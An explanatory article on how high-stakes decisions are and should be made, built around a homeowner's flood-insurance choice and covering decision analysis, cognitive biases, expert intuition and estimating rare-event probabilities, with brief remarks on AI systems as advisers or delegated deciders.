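# High-stakes decisions by people and machines: how they should be made, how they are made, and what helps

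## What makes a decision high-stakes, and three ways to study it

A high-stakes decision is one that could cause great distress or a large loss of money, health or life, and that is hard to reverse. A patient choosing between two cancer treatments and a family deciding whether to insure a house beside a river both face one. Researchers ask three questions: how an ideally consistent person would decide, how people do decide, and what helps real people decide better. Decision analysis has offered one answer to the last question since the 1960s. An analyst breaks a decision into options, uncertainties and values, then compares the options by calculation.

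The definition follows *High Stakes Decision Making*, a review by Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues (2002). A decision is high-stakes if it could lead to a large financial or emotional loss and is also hard to reverse. A decision with only one of these properties is a milder problem, because a dangerous choice that can still be undone leaves time to correct a mistake, and an irreversible choice between two brands of coffee can do little harm.

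Neither property depends on probability. The review concentrates on unlikely losses, and on individuals more than governments, though it suggests that most of the lessons would carry over to firms and public bodies. The definition also covers likelier losses. For example, a patient with a 1 in 10 chance of dying during treatment is making a high-stakes decision. The review doesn't specify how large a loss must be. A loss of $200,000 would ruin many households, while a big insurer pays claims of that size every week. Besides having the two properties, the cases all involve decisions that people get almost no practice at making.

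### The Brown River problem

Kunreuther and colleagues illustrate the definition with a homeowner on the banks of the Brown River who is deciding whether to buy flood insurance. The river is not well known for flooding, but a severe flood could destroy her house. They give no figures, so suppose that her total wealth is $300,000, the chance of a flood in a given year is 1 in 100, a flood would cost her $200,000, and an insurer offers full cover for the year for $2,500.

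She can change her mind every year, but once a flood has come she can't undo a decision to decline, because no insurer sells cover for damage that has already happened. She loses $2,500 if she comes to regret buying, compared with $200,000 if she comes to regret declining.

Many statisticians treat a probability such as this 1 in 100 as a long-run frequency, here the share of years in which the river floods. Decision analysts usually treat it as a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects the event given everything she knows. A century of flood records should shape that belief, but she can form one without any records, and two well-informed neighbours can arrive at different probabilities. Treating probability as a belief lets an analyst assign one to an event that can happen at most once.

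The expected value of a gamble is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by its probability. The homeowner's expected loss from flooding is 0.01 × $200,000, or $2,000 a year, which is $500 less than the premium. In terms of her wealth at the end of the year, the choice looks like this:

| Choice | No flood (99 in 100) | Flood (1 in 100) | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy cover | $297,500 | $297,500 | $297,500 |
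| Decline | $300,000 | $100,000 | $298,000 |

Someone who looks only at averages therefore declines. She would decline most other insurance too, because an insurer normally has to charge more than the expected loss to stay in business.

Expected utility replaces the dollars with the value the person puts on each outcome, then averages those values in the same way. Suppose she scores wealth of $300,000 as 1 and wealth of $100,000 as 0. Declining then has an expected utility of 0.99, so buying cover is better if she scores $297,500 above 0.99. If every dollar mattered equally to her, $297,500 would score 0.9875 and she would decline. If the dollars that keep her out of hardship matter more to her than the last few thousand, the score rises and she may well buy. Two people with the same facts can therefore choose differently without either making a mistake.

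A decision tree is a diagram of the same problem. Squares stand for choices and circles for chance events, and every path through the branches ends in an outcome. The analyst works backwards from the outcomes, replacing each circle with its expected utility and keeping only the best branch at each square. The homeowner's tree has one square and one circle, so it shows little that the table doesn't. It becomes useful if she can first pay an engineer to survey the site. She then chooses whether to commission the survey, sees any findings, chooses whether to insure, and learns whether the river floods. The value of the survey depends on what she would do after each possible finding, which is hard to keep track of without a diagram.

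### The ideal chooser, the real one and the adviser

Bell, Raiffa and Tversky (1988), in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, distinguish three ways to study decisions. A normative theory describes how an idealised reasoner, with no anxieties and unlimited powers of calculation, would choose. It starts from axioms, commonly including transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C as well. A descriptive theory covers how people actually think and choose. Prescriptive work is the search for whatever helps a particular person, with her own limits and worries, to choose better. Some other writers use "normative" and "prescriptive" as synonyms.

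A normative theory has to offer an acceptable ideal of rational choice, a descriptive theory has to match the choices that researchers observe, and a prescriptive method has to help people make decisions. Evidence against one may therefore not count against another. For example, most people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This is evidence against transitivity as a description of behaviour, but it doesn't show that such preferences are wise, and an adviser would need to help a client with these preferences sort them out.

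The three views differ in how they treat the results of a study by McNeil and colleagues, which Bell and colleagues discuss at length. The researchers asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between two treatments, using figures for surgery and radiation therapy. Of 100 people who had treatment A, 10 died during it and 38 were alive after five years. Of 100 who had treatment B, none died during it and 26 were alive after five years. Some participants read these figures as survival rates and others read them as death rates. Among those who read survival rates, 37% chose treatment B, compared with 61% of those who read death rates.

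An ideal chooser would pick the same treatment either way, because the two versions contain the same information. Normative theory adds little beyond that. A descriptive theory must explain why people's choices change with the wording. The adviser is in the most awkward position, because she has to choose some wording. When McNeil's group showed people both versions side by side, their choices were much closer to those of people who had seen only death rates, so this did not produce a neutral answer. Most participants who learned that they had been inconsistent wanted to change one of their answers, but they could not tell which.

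Bell and colleagues then describe how an adviser might help a hypothetical patient, Ms Jones, choose between two treatments. She imagines an urn of 100 balls, each labelled with one outcome for treatment A and one for treatment B, in proportions that match the data. The adviser can arrange the labels so that 78 balls carry the same outcome for both treatments and give her no reason to prefer either. Among the other 22, treatment A leads to death during treatment on 10 balls and survival beyond five years on 12. Treatment B leads to death within the first year on one ball and survival for one to five years on 21. The adviser can then ask a simpler question, whether Ms Jones would give up a certain one to five years of life for an even chance of dying at once or living beyond five years. If she would, she should choose treatment A, because its odds are slightly better than even.

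Ms Jones can still resist this argument. She might ask whether she would later find out how the other treatment would have turned out, because she would find that knowledge hard to live with. The urn comparison leaves out regret. Whether regret should count depends on her values, and an adviser who ignores it may talk her into a consistent choice that she does not want.

### From Ramsey to decision analysis

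The theory is older than the practice. In 1926 the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a person's degree of belief by the odds at which she would bet. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few consistency axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. Their proof assumed that the probabilities were known. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage removed that assumption by deriving both a person's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences.

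Howard Raiffa, the second author of the 1988 chapter, did much to turn these theorems into a method. In his memoir *Decision Analysis* (2002), Raiffa says that while teaching classical statistics at Columbia, he came to think it was largely irrelevant to decisions. He kept quiet about it because his colleagues so disliked probabilities based on judgment. In 1957 he received an offer from Harvard, where the business school taught from real cases in which managers faced uncertainties that no sample could resolve. He and a colleague, Robert Schlaifer, began collecting probabilities from engineers and marketing specialists instead. Raiffa drew decision trees because his students were bright but had little mathematics, and his approach became known as "Decision-Tree Analysis", which was shortened to "Decision Analysis" after a few years.

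Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, arrived at the same name independently. *Engineering Good Decisions* (Matheson, 2026), a tribute by four of Howard's associates, traces the name to a seminar for General Electric executives, one of whom asked whether Howard's teaching could help with a decision about nuclear waste. Howard said that of course it could, then spent the night wondering how. His 1966 paper was the first to use the term in print.

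Keeney's introductory overview, *Decision Analysis*, describes the method as "a formalization of common sense" for problems too complex to handle informally. In *An Assessment of Decision Analysis*, Howard (1980) set out critics' objections that taking a problem apart and reassembling it may distort it or leave out considerations that are hard to quantify, and that a thorough analysis may make a decision with questionable aims look respectable. He still judged it the most effective decision method yet proposed, but there was little evidence for this. Eight years later, Bell and colleagues, who favoured the method, conceded that they could cite no trial comparing people trained in it with an untrained control group, only some laboratory results that they did not expect to convince a sceptic.

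### Seven departures from the standard

The descriptive evidence was much fuller. Kunreuther and colleagues concluded from some forty years of research that the prospect of catastrophe does little to stop people deciding by simple rules of thumb. They list seven ways in which the resulting choices depart from the normative standard:

- People neglect probability, either by never asking for the figure or by treating a small chance as zero.
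- They look only a short way ahead, so that a cost today outweighs a larger benefit years away.
- They rely on feeling, and respond to how good or dreadful an option sounds.
- Under stress they fix on a few cues and simplify further.
- When they do not know how to decide, they copy other people, who may know no more than they do.
- Faced with a hard choice, they keep the status quo or avoid choosing at all.
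- They fail to learn from experience, because rare disasters supply little feedback and people misread what there is.

The same habits serve well enough elsewhere. Someone who assumes that tomorrow's weather will resemble today's is usually right, and being wrong does little harm. But a homeowner who reasons that way about floods may build on the flood plain once memories of the last flood fade. Kunreuther and colleagues therefore want people to recognise when a habit becomes dangerous, not to eliminate the habit altogether.

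Bell and colleagues also acknowledged that expected utility may not settle every high-stakes choice, because the chooser often knows neither the full range of consequences nor the probabilities. Often there is no single right answer to steer people towards. Their benchmark was the choice a person would think appropriate after careful training in decision analysis. This is a reasonable test only if the training clarifies what the person wants without replacing it, and they were not sure that it does. Instructors at Harvard made students think in terms of final wealth, as in the table above, because people who think in gains and losses tend to contradict themselves. A homeowner who feels the $2,500 as a loss might find the table enlightening, or might think it leaves out something she cares about. Bell and colleagues preferred to show people such tendencies and let them decide whether to revise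 their thinking.

### Three roles for a machine

Matheson recounts that several of Howard's students brought decision analysis into artificial intelligence in the 1980s, adding probability and expected utility to a field that then relied mostly on logic. The three views of decision-making came with it. In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) observe that designers build assumptions about good decisions into their systems, often without noticing. A designer with a normative outlook tends to build a system that recommends the optimal choice or flags departures from it. One who starts from how people actually decide will try to support their judgment and leave the choice with them.

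Turchi and colleagues describe AI systems that act as peers, as coaches or as provocateurs that challenge a person's assumptions. When the stakes are high, it matters more who has the authority to decide. A machine can act as an adviser, supplying a forecast or a recommendation while a person makes the decision. For example, software advises the homeowner that insurance looks worthwhile, and she chooses whether to buy it. A machine can also decide under human review, as when the software renews or drops the policy and she checks the decision and can overrule it. Or it can decide alone, managing her insurance from year to year without anyone reviewing its decisions. Only the last two roles involve delegation, which means giving the machine the authority to decide. Even then, the machine can pass a difficult case back to a person, which is called deferral.

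Review is less useful when a decision is hard to reverse. If a flood comes after the software drops the homeowner's policy but before her monthly check of its decisions, overruling it will be too late to help. The software's formal role can also differ from its real one. If the homeowner accepts every recommendation unread, the software is called an adviser but is making the decisions alone.

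## Deciding whether unaided judgment is good enough

A full analysis takes time and sometimes money, and most decisions don't need one. So the homeowner beside the Brown River has to start by asking whether her first judgment is good enough. Many people would assume it is, because they expect people to think properly when a house or a life is at stake, even though people are careless about small purchases.

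### Larger stakes

Experimenters can test part of this belief by paying people for correct answers. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that compared different levels of pay, including no pay. The most common result was no change in average performance, though higher pay often made the answers vary less.

Payment helped most on tasks where trying harder improves performance. In one study, people tried to remember 28 checks that an auditor might make. Those paid for each correct item recalled 12.0 on average, and those paid a flat fee recalled 9.8. In another experiment, payment seems to have reduced accuracy. Participants predicted which students would win honours, using the students' grades and a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants mostly followed the formula and got 66% right. Those who earned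 10 cents a prediction tended to use their own judgment instead, and got 63% right.

Camerer and Hogarth explain these mixed results by distinguishing effort from skill. Higher pay can make people try harder, but someone who doesn't know how to solve a problem may just work harder at the wrong method. They found no replicated study in which higher pay alone eliminated a violation of rational choice. However, they chose studies partly by what came to their attention. University ethics committees also rarely let experimenters impose real losses, so Camerer and Hogarth could not tell whether the threat of losing money affects people differently from the chance of earning it.

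Most earlier experiments on bias had also used small sums. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) randomly offered 1,236 university students in Nairobi a bonus of either $1.30 or $130 for a correct answer. The larger bonus was slightly more than the median student's monthly income.

The students worked on problems that people often get wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, the bat costs 100 more than the ball, and the students had to find the price of the ball. The correct answer is 5 shillings, though 10 is tempting. In another, they had to work out how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive mammogram, if 1% of women screened have cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of healthy women also test positive. Out of 10,000 women, 80 with cancer and about 950 without it would test positive, so the answer is just under 8%.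 Most people guess far too high because they neglect how rare the disease is. In a third kind of problem, the students had to decide which cards to turn over to find out whether a rule was true.

| Task | Correct with $1.30 bonus | Correct with $130 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 38% | 48% |
| Probability problems, in percentages | 11% | 8% |
| Probability problems, in numbers of people | 25% | 33% |
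| Testing a rule about coloured cards | 19% | 14% |
| Testing a rule about the drinking age | 59% | 62% |

Students offered the larger bonus spent 39% longer on their answers, but only the improvement on the first task was statistically significant. In a sixth task, students estimated quantities after seeing an arbitrary number. The number pulled their estimates towards it, and the larger bonus did not reduce this effect. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 researchers and students of experimental economics to predict the results. On average, they overestimated the benefit of the larger bonus, predicting that it would improve performance by about 25%.

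The tempting puzzles are easy to check, so slowing down is enough to catch the mistake. The mammogram problem needs a method, and a student who had never learned one could not work it out in another two minutes. This is fairly strong evidence that caring about the answer does not by itself remove bias. It's weaker evidence about the homeowner, who has weeks to decide and can ask an engineer. High stakes could help her if they prompt her to ask one. They may also make her more cautious, but accepting less risk doesn't mean she is reasoning better.

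### Stress

A large possible loss is also frightening. Kunreuther and colleagues found that people under stress attend to fewer cues, but were unsure whether this makes decisions worse. Attending to fewer cues can help when a few obvious ones carry most of the useful information, because people then use those more reliably, but it does harm when many considerations matter at once. For example, a patient who can think only about dying in surgery may overlook that surgery offers a better chance of being alive in five years.

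Their example of harm was Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941. They reported that discussions among Japanese leaders became more rhetorical and less integrative as the attack approached. The original study, Levi and Tetlock's *A Cognitive Analysis of Japan's 1941 Decision for War* (1980), found only weak evidence that thinking had become simpler. It compared translated records of what the leaders said early and late in the crisis. One of its measures was integrative complexity, which is high when a speaker recognises several legitimate points of view and connects them.

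The setting made a clearer difference. Leaders spoke in less complex terms at Liaison Conferences, where they worked out policy, than at Imperial Conferences, where they presented it to the Emperor. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Japanese Policy and Strategy Mid War* (1959), the leaders always reached agreement before an Imperial Conference and never changed anything during it. They therefore spoke in more complex terms after they had decided, which suggests that complex speech is a poor sign of careful choice.

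Other crises fit the stress explanation better. *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) reports that the complexity of leaders' statements fell before the First World War and the Korean War, while crises in which it stayed high often ended in a peaceful settlement. But a decision to go to war could also lower complexity, since leaders who have made that decision have less reason to discuss their opponents' point of view.

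Laboratory results are just as mixed. The meta-analysis *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* combined 11 studies and found that brief stress did not consistently increase people's preference for smaller, earlier rewards. In the brain-imaging study *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, participants chose risky lotteries less often after stress, contrary to an earlier meta-analysis. *Do nurses reason 'adaptively' in time limited situations* found that nurses in a simulated acute-care setting judged about as well under a 20-second limit as without one. But the limit put them under only mild pressure, and an earlier study had found that nurses' judgments became significantly worse under time pressure. These results are hard to extend to someone who may lose her house. Feeling stressed is probably not enough reason to distrust a judgment, but it is a good reason to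 check whether the judgment leaves out something important.

### Copying other people

People who don't know how to make a decision can copy what others did. Kunreuther and colleagues cite surveys of people who bought flood or earthquake insurance in the 1970s. The buyers said their main reason was that someone else had bought it. But many people who were already insured knew little about the price of insurance or the risk of a disaster, so the new buyers may have been repeating their mistakes.

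Copying works better when the people being copied have formed their opinions separately. In an interview for McKinsey's *Strategic decisions*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes an experiment in which people guess how many coins are in a jar. If they guess independently, the average becomes more accurate as more people join in. If they hear one another's guesses, the earlier guesses influence the later ones, and people end up sharing the same error. Likewise, the homeowner would learn a good deal if ten neighbours had each studied the flood records and then bought insurance, but she would learn only one person's opinion if nine of them had copied the first.

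### The case for experienced judgment

Most of this evidence comes from students or from people facing an unfamiliar problem. Researchers in naturalistic decision making, who study professionals at work, think it makes unaided judgment look worse than it is. The psychologist Gary Klein helped found the field with a 1986 study of fire commanders, which he and Kahneman describe in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009).

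Klein's team found that fire commanders under time pressure usually came up with just one option, though the team had expected them to compare two. A commander recognised the kind of fire he was facing, and a plausible action came to mind. He imagined carrying it out, went ahead if it seemed likely to work, and adjusted it if he saw a flaw. He considered another option only if he couldn't easily fix the first. Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision, and researchers have since found the same pattern among military commanders and managers of offshore oil installations.

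Such recognition can draw on knowledge that nobody has written down. Some nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and identified the signs the nurses were using. Some of these signs were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then used the signs to train new nurses.

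Becker (2020), in *Beware the Normative Fallacy*, argues that researchers who start from a normative model can mistake good judgment for error. He imagines a software team with one critical bug and 19 severe ones, where fixing the critical bug is worth as much as fixing four severe ones. One plan has a 90% chance of fixing the critical bug, and another has a 33% chance of fixing everything. The second plan has about twice the expected value, yet many people would choose the first, perhaps because it is easier to explain to clients, would relieve the team, or could reveal how to fix the other bugs. The calculation leaves out these benefits. A decision analyst could reply that it should include them, but she would first have to ask people about them.

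Becker adds that experienced professionals often do better than formal methods, in a fraction of the time. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they rarely compare options. Naturalistic researchers usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues and their record of success. These can show that one commander is better than another, but not that the better one chooses as well as anyone could. A harder test is to compare experts' judgments with those produced by a formula or other mechanical rule. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 such studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. The rule was more accurate in 63, the experts in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65.

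### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting the errors of intuition, and Klein its successes. They worked together for several years to find out where they disagreed, and were surprised to agree about most things. Both accepted the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is simply recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings to mind something the expert has learned. Two conditions follow from this definition.

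First, the environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues. Kahneman and Klein think that a burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses. Public information doesn't reliably predict a rise in a share's price, because if it did, buyers would already have pushed the price up. A regular environment can still involve luck. A good poker player loses many hands, but she can learn which bets are favourable.

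Second, the person must have had a chance to learn the cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands between them, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

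Confidence is no substitute for these conditions. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure that he could tell who would do well, and still felt sure after results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless. People tend to feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is limited or unreliable.

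An experienced fire commander meets both conditions in an ordinary house fire, but not in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding around its steel frame, because he has had no chance to learn how such a building behaves.

Kahneman gives surgeons as an example of people who can learn good intuitions, because they perform the same operation many times and discover what tends to go wrong. But expertise often covers only part of a job. A surgeon quickly sees whether she has stopped the bleeding. She may not learn for years, if ever, whether her patients would have lived longer without surgery, so her instincts about whether to operate deserve less trust than her instincts during the operation.

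Someone who buys flood insurance only once fails the second condition, because she has had no practice at judging flood risk. Rivers are fairly regular, and an engineer with long records can estimate how often one floods, but even living beside the river would teach her little. If the chance of a flood is 1 in 100 each year, she has about a 74% chance of seeing none in thirty years. If it were 2 in 100, she would still have about a 55% chance of seeing none. She should calculate from the records instead of relying on her own judgment.

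Kahneman and Klein still differ about cases in between, such as a company's decision to buy a competitor. In the McKinsey interview, Klein says these situations have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. Kahneman is warier when a problem is nearly unique, and would have executives postpone intuition until they have gathered the facts. The difference matters less in practice because Klein would also never act on a gut feeling without examining it. Kahneman accepts that people have to follow their intuition when they have no time to examine it.

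### A test for a decision in hand

These conditions suggest five questions that a person can ask herself before she decides:

1. Can I wait? If delay would do serious harm, I should act on my best judgment now.
2. Do situations like this give reliable signs of what will happen next?
3. Have I made this particular decision many times, as opposed to working in the same field?
4. Did I learn quickly and clearly how those decisions turned out?
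5. Is this case similar to the ones I learned from?

If she can wait and answers yes to the other four questions, she can rely on her judgment after imagining how her choice might go wrong. If she answers no to any of those four, she should write down her options, how likely each outcome is, and what she values before she chooses, no matter how sure she feels.

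## Estimating the chance of a rare, severe loss

We have assumed so far that the homeowner's chance of a flood is 1 in 100 a year, and her decision depends heavily on that figure. If every dollar matters equally to her, paying a $2,500 premium to avoid a $200,000 loss is worthwhile once the chance exceeds 1 in 80. She should buy the insurance if the chance is 1 in 50, but at 1 in 500 the premium is more than six times her expected loss. So she needs a way to tell whether her chance is closer to 1 in 50 or 1 in 500.

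### Building the estimate

An analyst usually starts with a base rate, which is how often the event has happened in similar cases. Suppose the records for the Brown River go back 60 years and contain no flood high enough to reach the house. The raw rate is zero, which is a poor estimate because a river with a 1 in 100 chance of flooding each year has about a 55% chance of going 60 years without a flood. Even a river with a 1 in 20 chance each year has about a 5% chance of doing so. The records therefore make a high yearly chance of flooding unlikely, but they are too short to show whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

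Records of smaller floods can help engineers estimate the chance of an extreme one. American engineers mostly rely on flood frequency analysis, which uses a river's past flows to estimate how often its flow exceeds a given level. They fit a curve to the highest flow in each year, then extend it to flows that nobody has recorded. They can also pool records from similar rivers. For these steps, they have to assume that extreme floods follow the same pattern as ordinary ones and that the climate and the land upstream have not changed much.

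Some losses have no useful history, so the analyst breaks them into stages. An event tree starts with a trigger, such as high water, and follows what could happen next. A fault tree starts with the loss and works back through the combinations of causes that could produce it.

Suppose the house can flood in two ways. The river can top its bank, which has a 0.75% chance each year. Or high water, which comes one year in ten, can push back up a drain if both of the drain's valves fail. Each valve fails one time in 20. If the failures are independent, the chance of flooding through the drain is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.025% a year, and the total is about 1 in 130. But the same silt could jam both valves. If the second valve fails half the time when the first has failed, the drain adds 0.25% and the total rises to 1 in 100. (Adding the two routes double-counts years in which both occur, but there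 are very few of these.)

The arithmetic is easy, and the serious errors come from overlooking a branch or a shared cause. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar method to AI systems that generate text, multiplying a chain of conditional probabilities to estimate the chance of a particular harmful output. That chance may be as low as 1 in a billion, too small to measure by running the system and counting. For these systems, treating uncorrelated parts of the internal activity as independent mainly led to overestimates. In the valve example the error was an underestimate, so an analyst can't assume that her estimate errs on the safe side.

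For some branches, the only evidence is expert opinion. In a structured elicitation, the analyst first defines the event exactly, for example as "water above the ground floor at this address before the end of next year". She gives the experts the same evidence and collects their estimates before they talk to one another, for the reason Kahneman's coin-guessing experiment illustrates. The experts then explain their reasoning to one another and revise their estimates privately. An expert who finds small percentages hard to judge can compare the chance of the flood with the chance of drawing the only red ball from an urn of 100 or 1,000 balls. The analyst can also include questions whose answers she already knows, to find out whose estimates to weight most heavily.

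She still has to combine the answers. If three engineers say 1 in 50, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the ordinary average is about 1 in 97, while the geometric mean (the cube root of the three chances multiplied together) is about 1 in 171. Neither method is automatically correct, so she should also show the homeowner the three original figures.

### Checking the estimate

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they consider 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. To check this, an analyst groups past forecasts by stated probability and compares each group's probability with how often the events happened. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) reports such a check on a language model that forecast disruptions from news. After special training, the average gap between the model's stated probabilities and the observed frequencies fell from about 17 percentage points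 to about 5.

Someone who forecasts the long-run average every time may be well calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish a dangerous month from a safe one. So besides checking calibration, analysts use a scoring rule, which turns each forecast and outcome into a number. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

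Suppose a forecaster is scored by the squared difference between her forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If she believes the event has a 10% chance and says so, she will score 0.81 if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, so her expected score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. If she says 0% or 20% instead, her expected score is 0.10. A scoring rule is called proper if, as here, forecasters get the best expected score by stating their real beliefs.

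The Brier score barely penalises large relative errors in forecasts of rare events. If the true chance is 1 in 100, a forecaster who says 1 in 1,000 is wrong by a factor of ten, but his score is worse by less than 0.0001 on average. A logarithmic score penalises him more heavily, making his expected penalty about 25% larger than that of someone who says 1 in 100. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes another family of proper scoring rules, designed for very small probabilities.

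### What people do instead

Many people never look for a probability. Huber, Wider and Huber (1997), in *Active information search and complete information presentation in naturalistic risky decision tasks*, gave people risky choices that were more realistic than the lotteries of most earlier experiments. According to Kunreuther and colleagues, the choices were managerial, and only 22% of the participants asked for information about probabilities. Another group received precise probabilities without asking, but fewer than 20% of them used the word "probability" while thinking aloud. The second figure is weaker evidence of neglect, because they may have considered likelihood in other words.

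When people do know the probability of a rare loss, they differ sharply in how they respond to it. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had participants bid real money for insurance against losing $4. At most probabilities from 1% to 90%, the average bid was close to the expected loss. At 1%, some participants bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss of 4 cents. McClelland and colleagues then raised the loss to $40 and repeated the 1% gamble for 50 rounds, and the split lasted to the end.

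People also split into two groups when large sums were at stake. In the insurance experiment in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, many people would pay nothing and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. An average of the two groups would describe hardly anyone. It would also be a poor guide for an adviser, because a homeowner who ignores the risk of a flood needs different help from one who can't stop thinking about it.

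One explanation for the zero bids is that people ignore risks below some threshold of probability. This would also explain the laboratory results in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), where people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. Insurance is usually most valuable against unlikely large losses, since most people can cover a small loss from savings.

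Kunreuther and Pauly (2001), in *Ignoring Disaster*, point out that ignoring a risk can be reasonable when finding out its size takes time or money. If the homeowner's first guess is 1 in 10,000 a year, her expected loss is only $20, and she may value the afternoon it takes to compare policies at more than that. But she is then relying on an unchecked guess to decide whether to check it, and such guesses can be badly wrong. *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta* reports that 28% of people surveyed in Dutch postcodes at risk of flooding expected their present address never to flood. Strong flood defences there justify a low estimate, but not zero. Respondents' answers also depended on how the question was worded. When the same people chose from a list of probability categories, only about 15% picked zero.

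### Risks people read about and risks they live with

People can also give a small probability too much weight. A patient who reads that a drug causes blindness in 1 person in 10,000 may think about little else. Prospect theory, which describes how people choose under risk, includes this tendency. But people who learn about a rare event from experience usually give it too little weight, according to work cited in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020), including a 2004 study by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues.

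In a typical experiment on this gap, one group reads the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The other group has to work out the odds by pressing buttons, and each press reveals one payoff drawn at random. Small samples explain much of the difference. If each press has a 10% chance of showing a loss, someone who presses seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing one. Those who do see one will overestimate how common it is, so the group's average estimate may be right while almost half its members believe there is no danger. People also give recent outcomes more weight, so a loss seen early may hardly affect their choice.

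Later researchers argued over whether unlucky samples explain the whole gap. The gap generally shrinks when people see a sample that matches the true odds, but it doesn't always disappear. A homeowner has both an official probability and her own memory of the river. In several earlier experiments, people with both kinds of information chose much like those who had only experience. But experience doesn't always override a written probability. Chaudhry and colleagues found that one continued to influence choices through 15 rounds of feedback, and the split in bids that McClelland's group observed lasted for 50. Nobody has fully explained why these results differ.

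A loss doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In two of the experiments by Chaudhry's group, participants who saw a loss in the fourth round were about 7 percentage points less likely to choose protection in the next round. They may have felt that another loss was not yet due. Kunreuther and colleagues report that people on flood plains often reason this way after a "100 year flood", assuming that another won't come for some time. If the chance of a flood is independent from year to year, a flood one year doesn't change the odds of one the next.

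### Making small probabilities easier to grasp

One aid is to give a number of people instead of a percentage. The students in Nairobi did better on probability problems written that way. Another is to compare the risk with a familiar one. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that someone who can't make sense of a probability of 0.000001 may understand it better beside the risk of a car accident. Neither aid shows people how much a risk should matter to them, and a frightening comparison could lead them to give it too much weight.

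Researchers have tested longer time frames more directly. If a flood has probability *p* each year and the years are independent, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one flood is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 1 in 100 chance over 25 years, this is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%.

| Period | 1 in 100 each year | 1 in 1,000 each year |
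|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 years | 10% | 1% |
| 25 years | 22% | 2.5% |
| 50 years | 39% | 5% |
| 100 years | 63% | 10% |

*Characters matter*, a study of flood messages, observes that the phrase "100-year flood" hides this growth. The phrase can also suggest that a flood is certain within a century, though a river with a 1% annual chance of such a flood has a 37% chance of going 100 years without one. The formula assumes that the annual risk stays the same. If it rose steadily from 1% to 2% over the 25 years, the total chance would be about 31%.

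Chaudhry's group ran six online experiments to test the effect of stating a risk over a longer time frame. In the first, participants started each round with $95 and could either give up $0.45 or accept a 1% chance of losing $45. Some read the 1% figure, and others read that there was a 26% chance of at least one loss in 30 plays. Most later versions presented the choice as whether to buy flood insurance. Only about one participant in 100 played for real money, but nobody knew in advance who would.

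| Experiment | Chose protection after reading the one-period chance | Increase after reading the 30-period chance |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract gamble | 58% | 12 points |
| Flood insurance | 62% | 15 points |
| Flood insurance, with earnings carried forward | 56% | 13 points |
| Flood insurance, participants from flood-prone counties | 72% | 6 points |
| Flood insurance, comparing several periods | 56% | 17 points |

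People made these choices in the first round, before anyone had seen a loss. The message had less effect in flood-prone counties, perhaps because most people there already chose insurance. A real campaign would most need to reach people in those counties, so the 6-point increase is probably a better guide to its effect than the 15-point one.

More people buying insurance doesn't prove that they understand the risk better. In the first experiment, the sure loss equalled the expected loss, so anyone who dislikes risk had a good reason to accept it. But the final experiment suggests that some participants were simply reacting to a bigger number. Chaudhry and colleagues showed people the same total probability over either 10 or 200 years. A 26% chance over 10 years means about 3% a year, while 26% over 200 years means about 0.15% a year. Yet when the total was below 50%, people bought insurance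 about equally often for both periods.

Some participants who read a five-year or ten-year figure made a different mistake. They dropped their insurance once that many rounds had passed without a flood, as if the danger were over. Giving people both the annual and the long-term figures is a sensible compromise. In the flood-prone counties, this raised purchases by 3 points over the annual figure alone, averaged across all rounds. Purchases were still 2 points lower than among people who saw only the 30-year figure, so the annual figure may have corrected some exaggerated impressions of the risk.

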